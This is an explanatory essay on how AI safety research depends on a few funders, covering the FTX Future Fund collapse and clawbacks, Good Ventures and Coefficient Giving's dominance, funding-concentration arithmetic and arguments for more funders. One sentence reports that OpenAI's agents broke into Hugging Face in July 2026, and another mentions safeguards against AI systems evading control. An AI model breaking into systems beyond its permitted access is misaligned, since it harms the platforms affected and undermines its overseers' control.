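# When Safety Work Depends on One Patron: AI Safety Funding, Open-Source Security and Platform Enforcement

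## How safety work comes to depend on one patron

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, AI safety researchers lost grant money they had been counting on from a charitable fund that FTX's founders financed. That same autumn, Elon Musk bought Twitter and cut the staff who dealt with abuse on the platform.

The researchers and the Twitter staff each relied on a patron. A patron is a person, company or government that supplies most of the money, staff, access or control a body needs to do its work. In such cases, the patron sustains enforcement capacity, which is the people, tools, money and authority available to find abuse or danger and act on it. On an online platform, most of this capacity is in the trust and safety department, which writes rules on abuse, detects breaches and acts on them. In open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, the capacity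 lies with maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes to a project and publish new versions. In AI, it lies with research groups, outside evaluators, safety teams inside the companies and a few government offices.

### Why one party ends up paying

Much of this work is a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who did not pay. When a volunteer fixes a flaw in shared code, every company that runs the code can use the fix. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI developers, who bear the cost of their safety measures but capture only part of the benefit. Each developer also has a reason to wait for the others to act. In an example from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a company benefits when its competitors tighten their security but would rather not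 pay to tighten its own.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained why one party tends to pay for protection that others share. They imagined two allied countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, each protected by the other's forces as well as its own. The same reasoning applies to two companies that rely on the same free software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a security audit costs $50,000. The larger company values a first audit at $110,000, a second at $70,000 and a third at $40,000, and the smaller company values each at half as much. On its own, the larger company would buy two audits and the smaller company one. If they share the results, the larger company still buys two, but the smaller company buys none, because a third audit is worth only $20,000 to it. The larger company then pays the whole cost and gets two thirds of the benefit.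 Neither company buys a third audit, although it would be worth $60,000 to them together, more than its cost.

So the model predicts that the group will buy too little and its keenest member will pay more than its share. Olson and Zeckhauser softened the second prediction, because free protection leaves the smaller ally better off and it may spend some of the gain on its own protection. The imbalance may also vanish in an all-out war, as when Britain kept up its war effort while the United States mobilised between 1941 and 1944. Their NATO figures for 1964 fit this prediction only loosely. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%, but Portugal, the second-smallest economy in the alliance, spent 7.7%.

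There is also good reason to suspect that AI firms do too little exploratory safety research. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains, the costs are fixed and come first, while much of the benefit goes to others. Mengesha (2026) describes the same imbalance in preparing for cases where prevention fails, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Both arguments are based on incentives and do not measure the shortfall.

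Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024), in an abstract quoted by Willison (2024), put the supply-side value of widely used open-source code, roughly what it would cost to write once, at $4.15 billion, and its value to users at $8.8 trillion. They found that 5% of the developers created 96% of the value to users. That is about 3,000 people, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The estimate shows that software used by almost every company can depend on very few people, though it doesn't measure how secure that software is.

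Safety work often exists only because a patron funds it. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a group with one very interested member comes closer to supplying what it needs than a group of equals does. He also noted that this member has trouble getting the others to pay, because they know it would suffer most if it carried out a threat to cut its own contribution. A philanthropist fits this pattern, except that the philanthropist's stake is mostly a matter of conviction. That conviction can change sooner than the need of a company that runs the software, which lasts for as long as the company runs it.

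The arrangement also puts the recipient's independence at risk. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that when smaller countries fell short on their United Nations quotas, the American share rose "to a degree that threatens the independence of the organization".

### Five ways a patron can fail the work

The simplest failure is that the patron becomes insolvent and promised payments stop. The bankruptcy estate may also attempt a clawback, which is a demand that recipients return money paid to them before the bankruptcy.

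Withdrawal happens when a solvent patron decides to stop its support, for example because a foundation changes its priorities, a company trims a budget, or a government loses an election. Patrons can also withdraw support other than money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the 2023 American executive order that required companies building powerful AI models to share safety details with the government. This source of oversight disappeared when the administration changed.

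In a transfer of control, the patron sells, and the body comes under an owner who never agreed to the old arrangement. Savings can keep an independent charity running through a patron's insolvency or withdrawal, but they are little help to a department inside a company, because the new owner controls them too.

Funding can also stop because of an administrative lapse, without anyone deciding to end it. A contract may expire before an official signs the renewal, or the only employee authorized to release a payment may leave. A lapse is easier to repair than the other failures because the patron may still want the work done, but the work can stop just as abruptly.

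Steering is harder to detect, because the money keeps coming. Recipients propose the projects the patron tends to fund, drop those it might dislike, and soften findings that would embarrass it, even if it never asks them to. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for an institution that would watch public sources for signs of AI escaping human control, recommends philanthropy as the main source of funds, arguing that money from the AI companies under watch would create a structural dependency. It also acknowledges that AI safety philanthropists hold particular assumptions about the nature and timing of the risk, which could shape what the institution monitors and how it frames its findings. A change of patron would therefore change the direction of the steering but might not end it.

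### Where the patron's power comes from

Resource dependence theory explains why recipients yield to their patrons. Its best-known form comes from Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), and its central idea from the sociologist Richard Emerson. As Davis and Cobb (2009) summarise it in *Resource Dependence Theory*, A has power over B when A controls resources that B values and cannot get elsewhere. Such power can run both ways. General Motors needed car bodies from Fisher Body, which needed General Motors as its main customer. A grantee seldom has anything that its patron needs as badly. Even a small contribution can create dependence, because a resource may make up a tiny part of an organisation's costs and still be essential. Pfeffer and Salancik called this criticality, and Nienhüser (2008) stresses it in a review also titled *Resource Dependence Theory*.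 For example, an outside evaluator with twenty donors cannot test an unreleased AI model if the developer refuses access.

Under the theory, a dependent organisation can look for other suppliers, form alliances, offer the powerful party a seat on its board, or merge with it. Davis and Cobb rank these steps by how much freedom the organisation gives up. Large reserves also reduce its dependence. Simply complying is risky, because a party that has got its way once will expect to do so again. Nienhüser judged the theory well confirmed on the whole, but noted that it does not predict when an organisation will comply and when it will resist. Davis and Cobb pointed out that the original studies of mergers and shared directors compared whole industries, so their findings may not hold for individual firms. Safety charities and volunteer software projects only partly resemble those firms, so for them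 the theory is most useful as a guide to where pressure is likely to arise.

### Measuring dependence

The concentration index, also known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, puts a number on how unevenly an organisation's funders share the load. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the funders' shares of total income, the index is the sum of their squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The concentration index is near 0 when there are many small funders and reaches 1 when there is only one. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of funders, which is how many equal-sized funders would produce the same concentration. For example, a hypothetical evaluator of AI models might get 70% of its income from one foundation and 10% from each of three others. Its index would be 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, and its effective number of funders would be 1.9, although it has four funders. Four equal funders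 would give an index of 0.25 and an effective number of 4.

Competition authorities use the same sum to judge mergers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page uses percentages, so its scale runs to 10,000, and classes a market above 1,800 points (0.18 on the scale used here) as highly concentrated. One funder with 43% of the income exceeds that threshold, however the others divide the rest. The threshold is meant for companies competing in a market, so it doesn't mark the point at which a charity is in danger.

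Measures of funding concentration depend on what counts as one source. Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman-Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, compare two organisations that each receive $100, one in streams of $1, $49 and $50 and the other in streams of $25, $25 and $50. Both score 0.50 if the first two streams are combined, but 0.49 and 0.375 if all three are counted separately. In data on 103,701 American nonprofits, Chikoto and colleagues found that combining streams often understated the links between concentration and financial health. Their most detailed measure counted thirteen types of income, not individual funders, so a charity funded by one donor and a charity funded by a thousand could get the same score. For the same reason, the finding by the advisory group Bridgespan (2025) that most nonprofits depend on one main category of revenue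 does not mean that most have a patron. Research is mixed on whether a lower index makes an organisation safer.

The index also gives no idea of how long an organisation would survive a loss. That is its runway:

runway = reserves ÷ (monthly costs − remaining monthly income)

Suppose the evaluator spends $100,000 a month, takes in the same amount, and holds $600,000 in reserve. If the main foundation leaves, the evaluator still receives $30,000 a month, which leaves a gap of $70,000. Without cuts, the reserves last 600,000 ÷ 70,000, or about 8.6 months. Reducing costs to $65,000 a month would double that to about 17 months, but the evaluator would have to cut roughly a third of its spending, probably on staff. If the foundation had gone bankrupt and its estate clawed back $200,000, the 8.6 months would fall to 5.7.

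Whether 8.6 months is long enough depends on who else might pay, so the most telling test of dependence is whether anyone could replace the main funder if it left. For the invented evaluator, a new majority funder would need to give more than $50,000 a month to cover most of the old budget, and $70,000 to restore it in full, seven times what any of the three remaining funders gives. The new funder would have to decide before the reserves ran out. The evaluator would also have to be able to take the money without compromising its work, which might exclude the AI companies whose models it tests.

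Two organisations with the same index can get different results on this test, because the index measures their current income and not the income they could find. An index of 0.52 is less alarming in a field with five large foundations than in a field with one. A low index can also be misleading if four equal funders all hold their wealth in the same company's shares or all follow the same adviser. When the patron supplies something other than money, the test is whether anyone else could supply it in time. For a trust-and-safety department, usually no one else could, because the platform's owner would still decide whether the department existed even if outside donors offered to pay its salaries.

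## The FTX Future Fund and its AI safety grantees

In February 2022 the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, launched the FTX Future Fund to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. Bankman-Fried belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give where their money will do the most good. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and, in principle, up to $1 billion, according to its launch announcement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). The safe development of AI was one of its areas of interest. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had come from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

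The fund gave quickly and let many other people choose the recipients. More than 100 "regrantors" received budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and staff usually reviewed their recommendations within 72 hours. By mid-June, according to an update from the FTX Future Fund (2022), it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them, worth about $20 million, and regrantors had picked 60 of the 76. All the money came from one business empire, so the regrantors count as a single funder on the concentration index, even though a young researcher could have taken them for dozens of separate donors.

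### What the totals count

Published totals for FTX's giving run from about $100 million to more than $530 million, mostly because they count different things. The Future Fund had committed $132 million by mid-June 2022. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. Some of those grants were payable in instalments, so neither figure shows how much money grantees had received. *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (Gamboa, 2022) reports $190 million, a broader total that covers the whole FTX Foundation and related nonprofits.

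Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's red flags were seen in all corners of his empire* cites a person familiar with the fund as saying it would never pay about $90 million of what it had promised. If the fund had promised $160 million by 1 September, that leaves about $70 million paid, or more if it made further grants after that date. *Future Fund*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts its grants at around $100 million. Recipients therefore probably got between $70 million and $100 million.

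*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the largest total, a New York Times figure of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Future Fund had earmarked about $30 million for AI safety, which is consistent with the $20 million it had reported for AI in June.

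### The collapse and the unpaid grants

In early November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, much of which FTX had already spent, and the exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before. In their open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported on the morning of the 11th that the team had resigned on Thursday, though some accounts date the resignation to the 11th.

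Some grantees never received their money. One, a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science, had to leave Cambridge, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* (2023). Others were afraid to spend what they had received. The charity 1Day Sooner had received $350,000 in August for work on pandemics and left it unspent. It had already spent an earlier $25,000, which turned out to have come from North Dimension, one of the companies in the bankruptcy.

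Two organisations turned down Future Fund grants months before FTX collapsed. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, refused $7.5 million after due diligence, and the research organisation MITRE refused $485,000. Neither explained why, so their refusals are weak evidence that other charities could have spotted the fraud. Ridge Barker, a lawyer at the firm Withers, pointed out to Bloomberg News that investors with far larger resources had examined FTX and missed the fraud.

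### How a bankruptcy reaches a charity

American bankruptcy law allows clawbacks for the sake of a fair division among creditors. The estate can bring two main kinds of claim.

A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, in this case from about mid-August 2022. Its purpose is to stop a failing company from paying its favourite creditors first. It is hard to apply to grants because a gift does not normally repay a debt, although an instalment due under a binding grant agreement might.

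A fraudulent-transfer claim covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, and state law can extend that to about four. Despite the name, the recipient need not have done anything wrong. The estate can win by showing that the company made the payment to cheat its creditors, or that it was insolvent and got less than fair value in return. A recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money only to the extent that it gave value in exchange. A shop that sold FTX computers worth $10,000 for $10,000 gave full value, but a charity that used a $10,000 grant to do excellent research gave FTX nothing that would help repay its customers.

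The FTX Foundation was not among the 130 or so companies that filed for bankruptcy, but its grantees were still at risk of having to return money. If the foundation's money came from a bankrupt company, the estate can recover it from later recipients. Those recipients have a defence if they took the money in exchange for something of value, in good faith and without knowing that the first transfer could be challenged. This defence protects a grantee's staff and landlord, who supplied work and office space, but it is much less clear that it protects the grantee itself.

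Spending the money is no defence either. The claim is for the amount transferred, so a charity that has spent a $1 million grant faces the same demand as one that still has it. The charity that has spent the grant has to use its reserves or ask other donors for the money.

Congress created a safe harbour for charitable gifts in 1998, but it covers only gifts from individuals and does not apply where the donor meant to defraud creditors. Oliver Habryka, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, has argued for extending it to foundations and corporations, and noted that judges who ruled against charities have called for reform. A commenter replied that the charities' causes had benefited from the grants while FTX's victims had not, and that a very short look-back period would encourage companies to give their money away once they knew they were failing. The reply is persuasive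 in this case because FTX made all its transfers to Lightcone within about seven months, ending in October 2022.

The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, American grantees were probably safe after November 2024 unless they were already being sued or had agreed to extend the deadline. Foreign law may allow more time, and one grantee in New Zealand expected to wait six years for certainty. Until the deadline passed, a prudent grantee could not count FTX money towards its runway, even if the money was already in its account.

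### Who repaid, and with whose money

The largest repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers service 80,000 Hours and other projects. In late 2023 Effective Ventures announced that the two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity paid about $22.5 million and the British one about $4.25 million. The estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019 in exchange, according to a forum discussion that Habryka started. Most of that money dated from more than four years before the bankruptcy, which made it harder to recover.

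Effective Ventures said that all the settlement money had either come from FTX or was used with the support of its original donor. Habryka guessed that this donor was Open Philanthropy. If so, the other large funder in the field bore part of the cost of FTX's failure. Effective Ventures then decided to split its projects into separate legal entities over one to two years, because the crisis had shown the disadvantages of keeping them in one organization.

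The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, had an easier time. It had received $1.25 million and spent little of it. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) says that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. ARC set the money aside and by 2024 had returned it to the estate, less legal and administrative costs. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX money.

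According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), FTX transferred at least $6.5 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and in October 2023 the FTX estate asked the court for a subpoena to obtain information about the payments and any contracts. The request was for records, not yet for money, and its outcome remains unclear.

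Grants made through intermediaries led to compromises over repayment. The charity evaluator GiveWell had received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary, the New Ventures Fund, and passed it on to the charities it recommends. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, which protected those charities.

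Lightcone was in the weakest position. It runs the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and it had received about $4 million from FTX, nearly all of it spent by the time of the collapse. Habryka offered the estate roughly $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 Lightcone had in assets and cash. The estate refused without a counter-offer and sued, adding to its claim a $1 million property deposit that, by Habryka's account, Lightcone had never owned. On legal advice, Habryka had not answered some of the estate's earlier messages, which he later thought was a mistake. Lightcone eventually settled with help from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had already lent it about $16 million to buy a hotel.

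All these organisations seem to have taken the money in good faith, and the lawyers Effective Ventures hired found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud. How much trouble each was in depended mainly on how much cash it had left and who else would support it. Stanford University, which had received about $5.5 million from FTX-related entities, could announce that it would return its gifts in full (Fortune, 2023).

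### The Anthropic shares

Anthropic, by contrast, could keep the $500 million it received from FTX, because FTX had bought shares that its estate could sell. In early 2024 a judge allowed FTX to sell its stake of about 8%, according to Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*. In March the estate raised more than $880 million from Anthropic shares, according to Fortune (2025). That is over thirty times what Effective Ventures repaid.

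The sale, a recovery in cryptocurrency prices and the discovery of missing assets let the estate repay customers far more than its advisers first expected, though it valued their claims at November 2022 prices. The clawbacks from safety charities made little difference. In January 2026 the estate was still suing Genesis Digital Assets for $1 billion, according to CoinDesk's *FTX estate sets next creditor payout date* (2026).

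A safety organisation was therefore more likely to keep money from a failing patron if it came as an investment rather than a gift. Few had that option, because a research charity has no shares to sell.

### The rescue, and the one large funder left

After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited Future Fund grantees to apply to it for funding. The *Application form for grantees impacted by recent events* was open to people who had never received their money, people who had received money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors, and people whose funding the collapse had disrupted in some other way. Their work had to concern AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy promised to answer urgent applications quickly, but it judged applications by its usual standard, which it expected to raise, and warned that it might reject a sizeable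 fraction.

It is unclear how much of the $90 million gap this filled. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* lists the programme among the foundation's grants without giving a total. AI safety grantees were eligible, but many others were not. In the Future Fund's June figures, about $48 million of the $132 million had gone to areas outside the three that the call named, such as economic growth. The programme also did little for organisations that had already spent their grants and now faced a claim. In 2023, Open Philanthropy declined Lightcone's request for money to settle with the estate or repay it.

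Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, and about 30% of its giving up to then had gone to long-term causes, including AI safety. If 2022 followed the same split, about $195 million went to those causes, compared with the $160 million that the Future Fund had awarded by September. Leaving smaller donors aside, the effective number of funders was roughly 2.0 before the collapse and 1 after it. Counting only the $70 million or so that the Future Fund probably paid, the earlier figure was 1.6, so the field was already less diversified than the promised grants suggested.

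The two funders were also less independent of each other than the index indicates. Open Philanthropy's assets lost almost half their value during 2022, mostly because the stock market fell, so it had much less money when the requests for help came. A former Open Philanthropy grantmaker led the Future Fund's team, which relied on Open Philanthropy staff for advice.

Even so, grantees lost an alternative source of funding. Commenting on the resignation letter from Beckstead and colleagues, someone from Lightcone said that Lightcone had taken FTX's money despite doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty because this would leave other funders with more to spend elsewhere, and because the money seemed to come with more freedom. The rescue could replace some of the money but not that freedom, because projects that a hundred regrantors had picked on their own judgment now had to satisfy the staff of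 a single foundation, which became the main funder of AI safety.

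## Good Ventures as the main funder of AI safety

Most of the money Open Philanthropy granted came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's staff looked for projects, investigated them and recommended grants, and Good Ventures decided whether to fund them. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving to mark its aim of helping more funders (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to *The story behind our new name*, the organisation had worked for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Good Ventures is still the largest funder it works with.

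Much of the field's enforcement capacity depends on this funding chain. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists grants for Cybench and MATS. Cybench is a test of AI models' hacking skills that evaluators run before a model's release, and MATS is a training programme that reports 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Another grantee, Redwood Research, designs safeguards meant to hold even if an AI system tries to get around them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

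### How concentrated the money is

Estimates compiled in August 2026 cover eleven funders of AI safety, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 10 | no estimate |
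| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | no estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

Coefficient gave 72% of the 2025 total. Its share alone contributes 0.52 of that year's concentration index of 0.54, and the effective number of funders is 1.8. In 2026, Coefficient's share is expected to fall to 56% and the index to 0.38, which would raise the effective number to 2.6. The effective number of 1 for the period after FTX's collapse left out smaller donors, so the increase from 1 to 1.8 does not show that the field became more diverse.

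Many of the inputs are best guesses. Coefficient's 2025 figure covers only the grants it published in two of its funds, so its true share may be higher. Longview's 2026 figure doubles what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess based on $130 million in grants announced so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. AISTOF's figure is a third of the $30 million it raised over three years, and it has not reported how much of that it spent. As a rough check, Coefficient estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, a range that includes the table's total for 2025.

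Some money also appears twice. Coefficient funds BlueDot, which now makes its own grants, and AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. Other funders share donors. Jaan Tallinn finances SFF, and he, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund are among the first donors to Lightcone Commons.

Coefficient passes on money from several donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. If those donors had also supplied a fifth of its AI grants, Good Ventures' share of the field would have been about 58%. The true figure is probably closer to 72%, because outside donors had given mostly to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

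An index for the whole field is also a poor measure of how concentrated any one grantee's funding is. A research group whose only funder is Coefficient has an index of 1, even if the field has many other funders.

### The withdrawal of June 2024

On 14 June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several "sub-causes", or lines of work within its larger programmes, and would not take on new causes in the near term. It said the sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. It also said that rapid expansion had overstretched its leaders, that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

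Those percentages are shares of the patron's giving, and a group that worked only on an abandoned topic could lose all its Good Ventures money. Neither organisation published a list of the topics. Berger named only research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which his staff had hoped to explore. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum added wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. The research group Rethink Priorities had relied on Good Ventures for much of its recent work on shrimp and insects. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, took over funding for the group's insect work through 2026, but months after the announcement the group's other invertebrate and wild-animal projects still had no secure funding.

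Good Ventures ruled out funding some kinds of right-of-centre policy advocacy in AI safety. It also seems to have ruled out funding Lightcone Infrastructure. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, said that Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer recommend grants to the organisation.

Moskovitz explained his reasons in a thread on the same forum. He had enough money, but each cause also used up "energy, attention, stress, political influence", which he described as more finite than capital. Insect welfare cost little, but after years of thought he was still not convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred to let someone who believed in it take over.

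Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did later. People in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because a group that received a 2019 grant for unrelated work went on to back Boudin. Moskovitz said he had not even voted for Boudin. When a commenter suggested that he endow an independent grantmaker and let it choose the grants, he answered that he had once proposed this, but that his team had persuaded him critics would still hold him responsible.

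Many readers summed this up as a fear of bad publicity. Moskovitz agreed that some grants harmed the reputation of the wider movement, but thought this summary was too narrow. He also wrote that he no longer sufficiently trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement. For years its staff had stood between him and the individual grants, but this protected grantees from his personal views only as long as he deferred to the staff.

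Habryka called the new policy a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions, and argued that AI risk was too complicated for anyone to dictate which conclusions people may reach. He also warned of chilling effects, which would be a form of steering, and expected a large one even in global health, where he thought the cuts themselves had done less damage. Moskovitz replied that if Habryka was right about how people felt, "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", but said he had not intended one and would try to mitigate it.

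Habryka went further in a podcast episode, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He said a project now had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent a written response. Habryka had lost funding for his own organisation, and much of his evidence comes from private conversations with people in and around Open Philanthropy. Nobody has counted the projects that researchers dropped or never proposed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

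Open Philanthropy accepted that its staff would face more constraints, but Berger would not call the change huge. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its work on AI governance, later wrote that most of the guesses he had seen about why Open Philanthropy turned projects down were wrong. He said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, and that several grantees regularly criticised the leading AI companies. In the past year it had also helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to organisations working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had dropped. This replaced part of the lost money, but those donors declined most of the recommendations they received.

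On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced a partial reversal. Good Ventures would now consider work on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas such as futurism. The announcement did not mention invertebrates or wild animals. The reversal on policy was also limited. The next day, Coefficient's article on the need for more funders still gave some conservative groups as an example of grantees that might not suit Good Ventures.

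The reversal came more than 15 months after the withdrawal. The hypothetical evaluator described earlier, with 8.6 months of runway, would have run out of money about seven months before the reversal. Relations with Habryka also improved. In 2026 he announced Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme, with Moskovitz among its first donors.

### One large funder or several

After the withdrawal, Berger described such reliance on one funder as a structural risk. In July 2026, Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, argued that two organisations the size of Coefficient would be better than one twice as big, and that a possible windfall of $37 billion or more from AI wealth offered a rare chance to create them.

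Lewars compares Coefficient to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. One programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether a grantee survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. Coefficient's blind spots become the field's, and a scandal there would damage everyone it funds. He also doubts that one organisation can be good at grants of every size, because a $100,000 grant to a new project needs a faster decision and more tolerance of risk than a $100 million grant to an established one.

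Lewars also doubts that a large funder can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient and GiveWell together granted about $1.4 billion in 2025, so their limit for 2026 would be about $2.8 billion. Coefficient's recruitment supports his view. When it advertised for AI grantmakers in May 2026, it expected each hire to move more than $30 million in the first year, and said that if it left a position unfilled, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. It extended the deadline because too few people had applied.

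The shortage of grantmakers is also an objection to Lewars's plan. New foundations would probably hire experienced staff away from the old ones, and if they all recruited from the same movement, they might make the same choices. Separate funders can also pay for the same project twice, or spend time checking with each other to avoid it. Lewars concedes that grantmaking at the new foundations would probably be worse at first.

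Lewars treats the unilateralist's curse as the most worrying objection. When several funders can each act alone, the most optimistic one can fund a harmful project that all the others reject. If each funder independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of five backs it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With fifteen funders it is 79%. Lewars answers that there is only enough money for a small number of large funders, probably fewer than fifteen, but on these invented figures five funders would still carry roughly four times the risk of one.

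The same arithmetic favours having several funders when the project is good. If each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it, five independent funders will all reject it only 0.2% of the time. Whether more funders would help therefore depends partly on how much damage a bad grant can do. A bad grant in most charity work usually just wastes money, but one in AI safety could speed up dangerous research, and the harm might be impossible to undo.

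Lewars' better answer is that funders can consult each other. The paper that introduced the curse recommended a principle of conformity, under which each party gives weight to the others' judgement before acting alone. If the five funders in the example took a majority vote, they would back the harmful project about 1% of the time and miss the good one about 16% of the time. Both rates are lower than a lone funder's, provided the funders' mistakes are independent. Funders who share staff, training and advisers will tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the advantage. Voting would also limit the freedom that makes a second funder valuable to a grantee whom the first has turned down.

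Lewars acknowledges an interest in the outcome. He runs Ultra Philanthropy, an advisory firm for major donors, and manages a small global health fund, and both could gain if donors looked beyond Coefficient. His judgement that the benefits of new funders outweigh the drawbacks therefore deserves somewhat less weight.

Coefficient Giving's own record supports part of his argument. In its article on the need for more funders, it admitted that it had been slow to recognize that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile. It also said it was glad that AISTOF had already been funding some of that research independently. AISTOF's $30 million over three years was a small fraction of Coefficient's budget, so a second funder may not need to be as large as the first to cover some of its mistakes, though it would need to be far larger than AISTOF to support the first funder's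 grantees if that funder withdrew.

### Caps, matches and new funders

According to Coefficient, many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If a grantee lets its main funder supply at most a share c of its income, each dollar from anyone else makes room for c ÷ (1 − c) dollars from the main funder. With a cap of one half, a new donor's dollar lets the grantee accept one more from Good Ventures, which Coefficient describes as an implicit match. With a cap of one fifth, it lets the grantee accept only 25 cents more. Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

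A cap protects a grantee only if other donors exist. In 2025 the other funders in the table gave $154 million. If every AI safety organisation had taken no more than half its income from Coefficient, and the other funders had given no more than they did, Coefficient could have given at most $154 million instead of $400 million. The field would have depended less on Coefficient but had much less money.

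This already affects individual organisations' budgets. During Coefficient's recruitment drive in 2026, a commenter who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for SFF named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why they still lacked it if Coefficient had money to spare. Muehlhauser did not discuss them individually, but said that groups Coefficient thought well of could still have funding gaps. He said some were trying to diversify their funding, and money from other sources was scarcer. Others could not use more money well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, or were waiting for its staff to assess them.

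GiveWell, which works outside AI safety, caps support from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses, according to a page it still updates (GiveWell, 2017). Its researchers could therefore keep working if Good Ventures left. The cap does not apply to grants to the charities GiveWell recommends. Lewars estimates that Coefficient has entrusted about $1 billion of this grantmaking to GiveWell so far, so those charities could still face a large loss.

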